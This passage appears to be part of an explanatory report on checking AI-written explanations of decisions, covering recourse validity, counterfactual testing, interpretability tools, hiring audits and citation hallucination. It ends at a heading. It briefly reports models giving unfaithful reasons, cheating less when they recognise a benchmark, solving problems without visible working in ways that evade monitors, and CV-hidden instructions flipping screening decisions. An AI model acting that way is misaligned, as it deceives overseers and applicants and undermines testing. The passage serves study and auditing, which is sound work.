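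Whoever chooses the explanation also has some power over the applicant. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender could tell her what would qualify her for an expensive loan and leave out what would qualify her for a cheap one.

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured how often the usual explanations name something a person could change to get a different decision. They trained models on public lending data and explained each refusal by listing up to four important factors, much as American lenders do. With one simple model, 41.0% of refused applicants could have obtained the loan by changing a single factor. Another 36.8% needed to change at least two together, and no change within the limits of the data would have helped the remaining 22.2%. Yet 77.3% of the lists produced by SHAP, a popular method for estimating how much each factor contributed,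 contained no factor that would have worked if changed alone. With a more complex model, changing the income of one applicant who earned 4,100 a month would have led to approval only if she had earned at least 581 less.

One might blame this on opaque statistical models. But the same thing happens under written rules that anyone can read.

### The family that owned a house

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family applying for American public housing that has assets above the limit and owns a home it could live in. Either fact is enough to bar the family under the federal rule (eCFR, *Restriction on assistance to families based on assets*). A small Google model, Gemma-4-12B, received the rules and the application and explained that the family's assets exceeded $100,000. It cited the correct regulation and didn't mention the house.

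The explanation is true, but if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the housing agency must refuse it again because of the house. The rule exempts a family that is offering its property for sale, so a family that knew about this second problem might have solved it by putting the house on the market. The model also gave the limit without adjusting it for inflation. HUD, the federal housing department, makes that adjustment, and its limit for 2026 is $105,574.

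These rules will soon matter to more people, because HUD will start enforcing the law behind them at most housing agencies on 1 January 2027 (*Notice PIH 2026-15*, 2026).

### Recourse validity

Arunkumar V proposes testing explanations like this one for recourse validity. An explanation passes if some change to the facts it cites, and to nothing else, would turn the refusal into an approval. Changing what the person asked for doesn't count, since a student who wants one grant gains nothing from hearing that she could have applied for another.

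Let D(x) be the decision on an application with facts x, and let Δ be the facts that the explanation cites, leaving out any that define the request. The explanation is recourse-valid if there is an application y such that

D(y) = ALLOW, and y matches x on every fact outside Δ.

The rules determine in advance which explanations will pass. Call a set of facts a reason if it guarantees refusal whatever the other facts are, and if no smaller part of it would do so. The family above has two reasons, {assets} and {house}. If all the reasons, again leaving out facts that define the request, are R₁ to Rₖ, then an explanation is recourse-valid exactly when

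Δ ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i from 1 to k.

In words, the cited facts must include at least one fact from every reason. Mathematicians call such a set a hitting set.

An explanation fails to give the applicant a remedy if, and only if, the facts it cites entirely miss one of the reasons for refusal. If they miss a reason, she can change every cited fact and that reason will still hold, so the refusal stands. Conversely, if no change to the cited facts would reverse the refusal, the remaining facts must be enough to guarantee it. They therefore contain a complete reason, which the explanation has missed.

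### Three reasons by hand

An invented family has three problems. Its assets are over the limit, and it owns a suitable home. It was also evicted over drugs less than three years ago, and the person responsible has not completed a rehabilitation programme. Under a simplified version of the rule, the eviction bars the family only until the three years are up or someone completes the programme. The three reasons are {assets}, {house} and {eviction, no programme}.

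| Facts the explanation cites | Reasons it misses | Could acting on it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | House; eviction | No |
| Assets, house | Eviction | No |
| Eviction, no programme | Assets; house | No |
| Assets, house, no programme | None | Yes |

The third explanation fails, even though it is true and describes one reason completely. The fourth succeeds without mentioning the eviction, because completing the programme is enough to deal with it. An explanation needs at least three facts to succeed, because the three reasons have no facts in common.

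When the reasons share a fact, one complete reason is enough. In a set of access rules modelled on the software site GitHub, every reason for refusing a user included the user's role, so a new role could remove them all at once. But in the other six sets of rules in the study, at least 95% of refusals with several reasons had no single reason that would have been enough.

### Testing the explanations

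Besides public housing, the seven rule systems covered food assistance, student aid and four sets of rules for controlling access to software and documents. Arunkumar V drew 30 refusals with one reason and 30 with several from each system, making 420 in all. Twenty language models received the rules, the request and the decision, and wrote 141,750 explanations under various instructions. The large models worked only on the refusals with several reasons. Another model picked out the facts each explanation cited, and a program applied the rules to see whether changing those facts could help. One person labelled 200 explanations and agreed with the automated verdict on 95% of them.

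The study then tested whether checking that an explanation is correct also reveals whether it is useful. It reports the result as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a check gives a higher score to a randomly chosen explanation that works than to a randomly chosen one that doesn't, with ties counting as half. A perfect check gets 1, and tossing a coin gets 0.5.

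Suppose the check gives a point for citing a true reason, and 90% of working explanations get it compared with 10% of failing ones. When a working explanation is compared with a failing one, the working one scores higher 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and ties 18% of the time. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. If 90% of the failing explanations also got the point, the AUROC would be 0.5, and the check would be useless for separating working explanations from failing ones even though it identified true reasons accurately.

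For the 11 smallest models, citing a true reason predicted an explanation's usefulness with an AUROC of 0.93 when the refusal had only one reason, but 0.49, about chance, when it had several. Across all 20 models, the figure for refusals with several reasons was also 0.49. Counting the facts an explanation cited did much better, at 0.75. Of 17,859 explanations that gave at least one reason in full, 37% could not have led to an approval.

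Better models mostly avoided the problem. When a refusal had several reasons, the five frontier models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote recourse-valid explanations 92% to 99% of the time, compared with 23% to 70% for the smallest models. Letting four open-weight models reason before answering raised their rates from 40–77% to 89–99%. But every group did worse as the number of reasons increased.

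| Independent reasons | Small models | Small models told to name every rule | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 59% | 90% | 99% |
| Three | 33% | 71% | 98% |
| Four or more | 12% | 43% | 84% |

The last row is based on only 34 refusals, but the drop is large, and more computation didn't reliably remove it. At a higher reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 76% to 93% on these refusals, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only from 76% to 78%.

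American credit notices could have the same problem, because the commentary on Regulation B discourages lenders from giving more than four reasons. If five facts would each be enough to cause a refusal, a lender could follow that advice and list four true reasons, and an applicant who fixed only those four would still be refused.

### What helped

The simplest fix was to instruct the model to name every rule or missing permission that caused the refusal. This improved all 14 open-weight models that had room to improve, by 14 to 61 percentage points. The explanations also became longer, and in most of the small models a larger share of the cited facts was irrelevant. Asking the model directly what the person needs to change made almost no difference in the three models that Arunkumar V tested.

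Those three models did better still, averaging 95%, when the prompt listed every reason, computed from the rules. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a related approach for CalFresh, California's food assistance programme, in which a language model translates the eligibility rules into formal logic and a solver checks whether an explanation complies with them. Somebody would still have to check the translation, because any rule it left out would be missing from every later check.

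Another model can also judge the explanations if it is asked the right question. When three judge models were asked whether the stated reasons were true, they gave high marks to between 84% and 89% of explanations, and their scores predicted usefulness poorly (AUROC 0.56 to 0.62). When they were asked whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named, GPT-6 Luna reached an AUROC of 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B reached 0.92, but the third judge reached only 0.67. An organisation should therefore test its judge on cases with known answers before relying on it.

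All these rates are optimistic, because an explanation counts as recourse-valid if any change to the facts it cites would work, even one it doesn't suggest. Arunkumar V also had 13 models address the applicant directly and then applied the changes they proposed. The advice worked as written in 8% to 56% of cases, although 37% to 95% of the explanations were recourse-valid.

Sometimes there is no remedy to describe. People can't change their age, and few can quickly change their citizenship. Among the sampled refusals with several reasons, applicants could have changed the result by changing facts within their control in only 13 of 30 food assistance cases, 13 of 30 student aid cases and 7 of 30 housing cases. Real applicants may fare better, because the study sampled from every possible combination of facts, including unusual ones. An honest letter in such a case would make clear that reapplying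 is pointless, but the study didn't measure whether models write such letters.

### When the model also decides

In Arunkumar V's study, the rules made every decision and the model only put it into words, so a program could work out exactly which changes would help. No program can list every set of facts that would make it "reasonable to stay" in a damp flat. The results also don't show how well a model explains a decision it has made itself, such as the council model's "Refuse".

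*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on making decisions and justifying them, in tasks ranging from government rules to basketball trades. On average, 40.2% of the correct decisions came with incomplete grounds. In one illustration, a model correctly rejects a claim that isn't covered, but the reason it gives is a missed deadline, for which the claimant has a valid waiver. A claimant who received that explanation could rebut it by proving the waiver, and the claim would still fail.

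Zhao and colleagues required a response to cover all the necessary grounds, so a sound argument that took a shortcut could fail. The 40.2% is therefore not a rate of useless explanations. Arunkumar V found that 23% of recourse-valid explanations were incomplete in a similar sense. Still, even the best of the 18 evaluators that Zhao and colleagues tested could barely detect the gaps, with an AUROC of 0.57.

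Ms Marsh faces the same risk if her council has a second ground for refusal. Suppose its rules also require two years' residence in the area and she has lived there for 18 months, but her letter mentions only the tenancy. She could prove that the flat was unfit for her son, win her review and then receive a new refusal based on residence, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission reissued its order after losing *Chenery*. Her adviser should ask the council at the start to confirm in writing whether it relies on any other ground.

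## Can outside testing or tools that read a model's internals explain an output?

Ms Marsh's adviser can ask the council for its other grounds, but the council may not know why the model produced "Refuse". Someone with access to the model could investigate this by experiment, without relying on anything the model wrote about itself.

One way to judge the resulting explanation is by how well it helps an observer predict what the model will do when its input changes, a measure called counterfactual simulatability. Karvonen and colleagues use this standard because applying it doesn't require knowing the true cause.

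The paragraph in Ms Marsh's letter implies such predictions. If tolerable damp was the reason, describing the damp as severe should make the model answer "Grant" more often, and deleting the officer's remark should make little difference. If the runs show the opposite, the paragraph is a bad explanation of the output, however convincing it sounds. The standard covers only behaviour, so an explanation can meet it without describing the model's internal calculations.

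### How CHIVE investigates an output

Karvonen and colleagues built an automated procedure called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to produce explanations that meet this standard. It starts with thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and runs the model under study 30 times on each. A second model, the investigator, reads the responses, flags unexpected behaviour, and writes a yes-or-no question to check whether a single response shows that behaviour. The question then stays fixed, so the investigator can't redefine the behaviour halfway through.

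Next, the investigator edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses, and has another model count how many show the behaviour. It runs 5 to 15 such experiments, some designed to rule out rival explanations. Finally, an independent judge model reviews the experiments and scores how well they support the explanation. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2, not counting the cost of running the model under study.

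The line of code that Gemma-3-27B misread shows how the experiments narrow down a cause. The model had to explain an animation script containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min,

where "random" is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and "floor" rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), the multiplication gives something from 0 to just under 10. Rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" cut the error from 26 of 30 responses to one, although the arithmetic was identical.

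The investigator then tried other edits.

| Version of the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original names, "max" and "min" | 87% |
| "a" and "min" | 17% |
| "max" and "offset" | 7% |
| "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Original names, without the surrounding code | 93% |
| Original names, with a comment explaining what each one does | 73% |

Neither original name caused the error often on its own. The error was common only when both names suggested the limits of a range, and the rest of the code made no difference. Someone who knew this could make a decent guess about whether untested names, such as "highest" and "lowest", would cause the error.

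The procedure can also expose a false reason. Qwen3-8B was asked to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. When the investigator moved the show from first on the list to last, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 runs. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers praised the quality of stockings they had chosen by position.

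### Testing a single decision

An auditor with the saved prompt could extend the engineer's fifty-run test of the officer's remark to other parts of Ms Marsh's file. Suppose the auditor got these results.

| Change to the prompt | "Refuse" in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Officer's remark deleted | 3 |
| GP's letter deleted | 22 |
| GP's letter now reports that the damp has put the boy in hospital twice | 20 |
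| Applicant's name changed | 21 |

The remark mattered, as before. The results for the GP's letter would be just as useful to Ms Marsh, because they suggest that the model gave medical evidence almost no weight, even when it was alarming. She couldn't have learned this from her refusal letter. The results wouldn't prove that the officer also ignored the evidence, but they would give her adviser a good reason to ask him.

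The small differences in the table mean nothing. When a model refuses about half the time, the standard error of the difference between two sets of 30 runs, which measures how much that difference typically varies by chance, is

√(0.25/30 + 0.25/30) ≈ 0.13,

or 13 percentage points. A change from 21 refusals to 22 is about 3 points, while the drop from 21 to 3 is 60. Karvonen and colleagues likewise counted an edit as having an effect only if it moved the rate by at least 50 points, and as having none if it moved the rate by 15 or less. They left out everything in between.

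Thirty runs would therefore miss a small bias. If the applicant's name changed the refusal rate by 5 percentage points, the auditor would need about 800 runs of each version for the difference to reach two standard errors. She might reasonably ignore an effect that small in one case, but among 5,000 applicants it could cause up to 250 extra refusals.

Changing one thing at a time can also hide a cause. Suppose that either the officer's remark or Ms Marsh's ending her tenancy would be enough to produce "Refuse". Deleting only one would leave the result unchanged, and a careless tester would conclude that neither mattered. The tester would have to delete both together to see their effect. A file with 20 facts has 190 pairs, and testing each pair 30 times would take 5,700 runs, so in practice somebody has to guess which combinations are worth testing.

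### Tools that read activations

Another approach is to examine the model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that turn activations into something a person can read.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks an activation down into a few "features" from a long list, each with a short label. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations.

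*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the third tool, which has two parts. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other is trained to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic explains that this indirect method is needed because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can grade the description directly. Training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as it went on.

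To test the tools, Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor model a transcript and a claim that an edit would substantially change the behaviour. The predictor estimated the probability that the claim was true, either from the transcript alone or with up to five uses of one tool. The table shows the predictor's AUROC across 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
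|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved the predictions, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. The tools didn't help with a second target model either. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings, but it found none.

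The main problem seems to be that the tools' output usually included both the edited detail and the behaviour, but not the causal link between them. Among 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included that link in three.

In one case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer. For Ms Marsh's file, a tool might similarly produce the descriptions "medical letter", "left voluntarily" and "refusal", which her adviser could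 have listed after reading the papers.

These tools have done better on models with deliberately implanted quirks. For example, researchers might train a model to keep a secret word, then look for it in the activations. The word stands out because it appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that a natural-language autoencoder helped automated investigators examine a model that researchers had intentionally misaligned. When an ordinary model misreads a file, however, the cause is usually one of many details already in the prompt. The tools might therefore be more useful for checking whether someone secretly trained a council's model to disfavour one estate than for explaining why it refused Ms Marsh.

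Tools that read a model's internals can also suggest explanations for people to test. Anthropic reports that natural-language autoencoders helped its researchers find the training data that had made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answer English questions in other languages. But when Karvonen and colleagues described that behaviour to two older Claude models without giving them access to activations, one model included the right cause in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and the other did so in six of ten.

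The negative result has limits. Karvonen and colleagues excluded methods that alter activations, such as replacing Texas with California, because altering the model comes close to running the experiment that the predictor is supposed to predict. They also used cases that anyone with access could settle by editing the prompt. The tools matter most when no simple edit can settle the question, such as whether a model treated a situation as a test without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues reasonably think that failure on the easier cases is a bad sign for the harder ones, but an unspoken suspicion is arguably more like the secret word than the channel name, since it need not appear anywhere in the prompt.

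Developers have also become less ambitious about explaining whole models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the Anthropic team studying models' internals has shifted from trying to understand their mechanisms fully to work that could improve safety within 18 months. Anthropic now uses tools that translate activations into text to support some of its monitors, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

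Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most individual neurons directly, even in models with trillions of parameters, without first using a sparse autoencoder to untangle them. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if this is correct, an outside reviewer would still need the model's parameters and a way to connect individual neurons to a particular refusal.

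One reason for Anthropic's change is that models can do more without writing it down, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found in its own tests. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among models AISI had tested was about six minutes. A chain of thought may therefore reveal less about newer models, which makes experiments on their behaviour more important.

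### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's experiments to train two Qwen models to predict whether an edit would change their responses. They then tested the models on moral disputes in which a user had given an opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B said in every case that its verdict would have been different without the opinion, so its answers couldn't show when the opinion had mattered. After training, it said this in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't (false alarms). On exam questions with planted cues, its false alarm rate was still 53% after training. On the moral disputes, the much larger Qwen3.5-397B never acknowledged the opinion's influence before training. After training, it did so in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered, but it raised no false alarms.

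On new CHIVE cases, both trained models predicted about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the transcripts. They don't seem to have done this by observing their own computation, because a Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the reverse was also true. Another group had found that a small model had an advantage in predicting itself in hint tests, so the question remains open. For now, a reviewer should treat a model's prediction about itself as an informed outsider's guess, and rerun the edited prompt if she can.

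### Auditing many decisions

An auditor can use the same logic to look for patterns across cases. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, November 2026) reports an audit of language models that screen job applicants.

They started with 14 Indian job descriptions, from software engineer to surgeon, and had GPT-5.6 write a CV for each that met all the requirements. For each job, they chose three required qualifications and made seven versions of the CV, one for each way of removing one, two or all three. They made seven more by adding preferred qualifications in the same way. With the original, that gave 15 CVs per job and 210 in all. Four open-weight models assessed each CV 20 times, for a total of 16,800 evaluations.

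The researchers controlled the CVs, so they knew which way each judgement should move. Human experts compared pairs of CVs and agreed with the intended order about 80% of the time, so a model that disagreed with that order was not always wrong.

The results depended heavily on the form of the answer. The table shows the share of jobs for which a model's average judgement fell by any amount after three required qualifications were removed from the CV.

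| Model | Shortlist or reject | Rating from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 36% | 71% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14% | 71% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79% | 93% | 100% |

MiniMax-M3's average score for a software engineering candidate dropped from 72.0 to 59.5 when all three qualifications were removed from the CV, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time. An auditor who looked only at the final decisions would have concluded that the qualifications had no influence. In a housing audit, she could ask the model for a score as well as "Refuse" or "Grant". But that would change the prompt, so she would be testing a slightly different system from the one officers use.

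The audit also found that the order of two CVs affected which one the models picked, a fault no applicant could have noticed. All four models were more likely to pick the stronger CV when it came second. When it came first, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time.

Roy and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in CV scores between surnames associated with India's protected castes and tribes and other surnames. But GPT-OSS-120B scored one weakened CV at 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers picked this example afterwards from many comparisons, so the gap may reflect chance rather than caste, though a real applicant named Pooja Nadar would have scored 23 points lower whatever the cause. In a parallel test with names associated with American racial and ethnic groups, they found 29 significant differences,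 all in Nemotron-3-Ultra.

Roy and colleagues also tried to manipulate the decisions, for example by hiding instructions in a CV. In all 93 cases where the decision flipped, the model's justification contained a new fault, such as marking a missing qualification as met. The candidate's evidence hadn't changed, so a new decision was likely to conflict with either that evidence or the model's own reasons. Where the decision stayed the same, new faults appeared in only 8 of 2,098 cases. A recruiter who compared the stated reasons with the CV would therefore have had a chance of catching every successful manipulation.

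The audit shows that an auditor can learn a lot about a system without seeing real applicants' files. It can't establish who would have been hired, because the CVs were artificial and no recruiters took part.

### What each method requires

| Method | What it needs | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning one decision with edits | The full original prompt, the same model version and the ability to query it | The council, or any reviewer who obtains the prompt |
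| Testing many invented cases | The ability to query the tool as officers use it | The council, or an auditor with its cooperation |
| Reading activations | The model's parameters and a tool that works with that model | The supplier, or a specialist if the model is open-weight |
| Training a model to predict its own behaviour | Thousands of experiments and the ability to train the model | Mainly suppliers and researchers |

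Ms Marsh may be more able to use the first method than it seems. If she obtained the prompt through a request for her personal data, her adviser could test it himself, since anyone can pay to use the main commercial models. Running ten versions of a 10,000-token prompt 30 times each would use 3 million input tokens. At the prices Karvonen and colleagues paid for Claude Opus, that would cost $15, plus about $3 for the 300 draft letters of 400 tokens each.

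The obstacles to testing are mostly about access rather than money. The council might withhold the software's standing instructions because they aren't her personal data, and without them her adviser would be testing a different prompt. The supplier may also have retired the version that produced "Refuse", in which case the test would show only how its replacement behaves.

A judge normally relies on evidence from the parties and wouldn't run the model herself. An ombudsman's investigator could ask the council to run the test, but would have to trust the council's account of what it ran. An auditor is in the best position if her contract gives her access to the live tool. None of them can read the activations of a closed commercial model unless the supplier cooperates.

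### When a model recognises a test

All these experiments rely on a model behaving the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Newer models often detect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test.

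Models sometimes behave differently when they notice they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

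Developers' own reports don't settle how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's review of internal activity linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts and 36% of Opus 5.5's. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

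A model might treat housing applicants more fairly when its input looks like an audit. Nobody has shown this happening, but the worry is reasonable because swapping the names on otherwise identical CVs is a well-known test for discrimination, and models' training data probably describes it many times. A council's model could pass such a test and still treat real applicants less fairly.

Rerunning Ms Marsh's saved prompt largely avoids this problem, because the model receives the same text as it did in April. Small, realistic edits to her file are also unlikely to look like a test, but hundreds of tidy, invented applications are more likely to. An auditor could reduce that risk by basing the invented applications on real files with the identifying details changed, sending them through the live tool among ordinary applications, and checking whether the model refuses them about as often as similar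 real ones.

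## Can a non-expert check an output without knowing how it was produced?

Testing a model takes access that Ms Marsh may never get, but readers can check some outputs without knowing anything about the model that produced them.

The clearest recent example comes from algebra. On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the famous Jacobian conjecture. Anthropic's model Claude Fable had helped to find it. The conjecture concerns sets of polynomial formulas that turn one list of numbers into another list of the same length. According to the conjecture, if the formulas never give the same result for two different inputs that are very close together, they never give the same result for any two different inputs.

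The counterexample consists of three formulas in three unknowns, the shortest of which is 2x − 3x²y − x³z. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao lists three inputs that all give the result (−0.25, 0, 0): (0, 0, −0.25), (1, −1.5, 6.5) and (−1, 1.5, 6.5). For the second input, the short formula gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, and anyone with a pocket calculator can do the rest. It takes a little more algebra to confirm that the Jacobian determinant, which has to be the same non-zero number everywhere, is always −2. This ensures that inputs close together never share a result.

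Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification", although he thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the formulas. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirms the example with the proof-checking program Isabelle, in an entry dated the day of the announcement. Nobody needs an explanation to accept the counterexample, but Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain in *Jacobian Conjecture* that the AI supplied none. They can account for which terms appear in the formulas but not for the numbers in front of those terms.

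### Why "reasonable" is harder than arithmetic

The counterexample is easy to check because everyone agrees on what would make it valid, and because the formulas and the three inputs are all the evidence needed, so nothing Alpöge left out could overturn it.

Few decisions about people are like that. "Her savings of £17,200 exceed the £16,000 limit" comes fairly close, since the claimant can compare the figure with her bank statement. But an exemption that the letter doesn't mention could still make the refusal wrong, even if every sentence in the letter is true.

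Ms Marsh's council has to decide whether she could "reasonably" have stayed in her flat. The officer must weigh the damp, the boy's asthma and anything else relevant, but the rule doesn't set how much each factor counts. Whether a flat is "suitable" also depends on who has to live in it. An asylum official deciding whether an account is "credible" often has no independent record to compare it with. The official can't rely on consistency alone, because false accounts can be consistent and frightened people can get dates wrong when telling the truth.

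Legislators use words like "reasonable" because they can't list every situation in advance. A council could replace "reasonable" with a checklist that anyone could verify, but it would then be applying a different rule, and an English court might find that it had fettered its discretion.

A reader can still check parts of the decision. Ms Marsh can see whether the letter has the right date for the end of her tenancy and whether it deals with the GP's evidence. These checks may reveal a mistake, but they can't establish that the officer gave each fact the right weight.

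### Three questions about a citation

Citations seem to offer an easy check because the reader only has to look up the source. Suppose Ms Marsh's letter had cited a court ruling for the claim that slight damp doesn't make a home unreasonable to live in. Her adviser could ask whether the ruling exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the model used it to reach "Refuse".

Whether a cited source exists is the easiest thing to check. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as invented if no such case existed or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. The share of invented citations fell from about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

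Small rates add up over a document. If each citation independently had a 6.57% chance of being invented, the chance of at least one invention among 20 would be

1 − 0.9343²⁰ ≈ 0.74.

At 1.23%, it would be about 0.22. Real errors probably cluster, so the true figures may be lower. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

A cited case may exist but not support the claim. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, somebody had cited a real authority for something it didn't support. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) requires an authority to support the claim in the right jurisdiction, at the right date and at the right stage of a case. A layperson could find the ruling cited in Ms Marsh's letter and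 read the quoted sentence without realising that a later court had overruled the decision.

Demir tested what models do when no available legal authority fits. He took 5,314 passages from American court opinions, each with a gap where the court had summarised an earlier case, and offered several summaries to fill it. In 1,670 passages he removed the right summary, making "none of these" the correct answer. Six language models picked a wrong summary in 38% to 86% of those passages. Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30%. But Jev also answered "none" for 26% of the passages where the right summary was available, compared with under 8% for every language model. The language models that could reason ran at low reasoning settings, so they might have done better with more computation.

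Looking up the citation can't answer the last question, whether the model used the source. A model could output "Refuse" because of the officer's remark and then cite a good ruling. This wouldn't matter to a judge who only wanted to know the law, but Ms Marsh would need a counterfactual test to find out what had decided her case.

### How often cited answers go wrong

Specialised legal tools look up passages in a database before they answer, which should make their citations more reliable. Demir cites an earlier evaluation that found false or misleading material in 17% to 33% of answers from such commercial tools. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that this evaluation seems to cover older versions. It also cites an April 2026 ruling, *US v Farris*, in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel.

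Vals' *VLAIR* (2025) reports a more favourable result. Lawyers and law librarians marked answers to about 200 American legal research questions without knowing who or what had written each answer. Three legal products and ChatGPT scored 74% to 78% overall, while practising lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. Accuracy averaged 80% for both the legal products and ChatGPT, but the legal products scored six points higher for the quality of their sources. Companies had to agree to take part and could withdraw before publication, so the products tested may be better than average. The lawyers' short answers may also have lost marks for leaving out points in the reference answer.

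Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight experimental systems on the GDPR and a French-language civil code. Depending on the system and the law, between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim. On the GDPR, one system based on GPT-5 made about 18 claims per answer, and on average only 1.5% of them were unsupported, but a fifth of its answers still contained at least one unsupported claim. A layperson would have to check around 18 mostly correct claims to find it. Questions written from a legal expert's point of view generally produced fewer errors than those written from a citizen's. In a separate set written by lawyers, questions containing a false assumption also produced poor results, and people without legal training are more likely to ask such questions.

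Far more people face the same difficulty when they use ordinary search engines. Google now puts AI Overviews, short generated answers with links, above many search results.

| | Trending searches, March and April 2026 | Health questions, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 98,020 individual claims | Answers to about 3,500 questions |
| Supported by the cited pages | 89% of claims | An estimated 57% of cited statements |
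| Other findings | 4% of claims conflicted with the cited pages | 21% of all statements were facts with no citation |

The first column comes from *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) and the second from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026). The two studies used different kinds of questions and different software to judge support, so the gap isn't evidence that the service got worse between spring and autumn. One of the health answers was to a parent who asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. It included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages gave.

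Agnoli and colleagues also found that an answer's accuracy, judged against criteria that doctors had written, was unrelated to how well its sources supported it. A model can state a true fact and link to the wrong page, or repeat a page that is wrong. A chatbot that cites more often can also be less accurate. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 gave citations in 97.8% of its answers and was 85.0% accurate, while Gemini 3 Pro gave them in 84.7% and was 93.7% accurate. The comparison covered only six chatbots, so it could have missed a moderate link between citing and accuracy.

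### Getting another model to check

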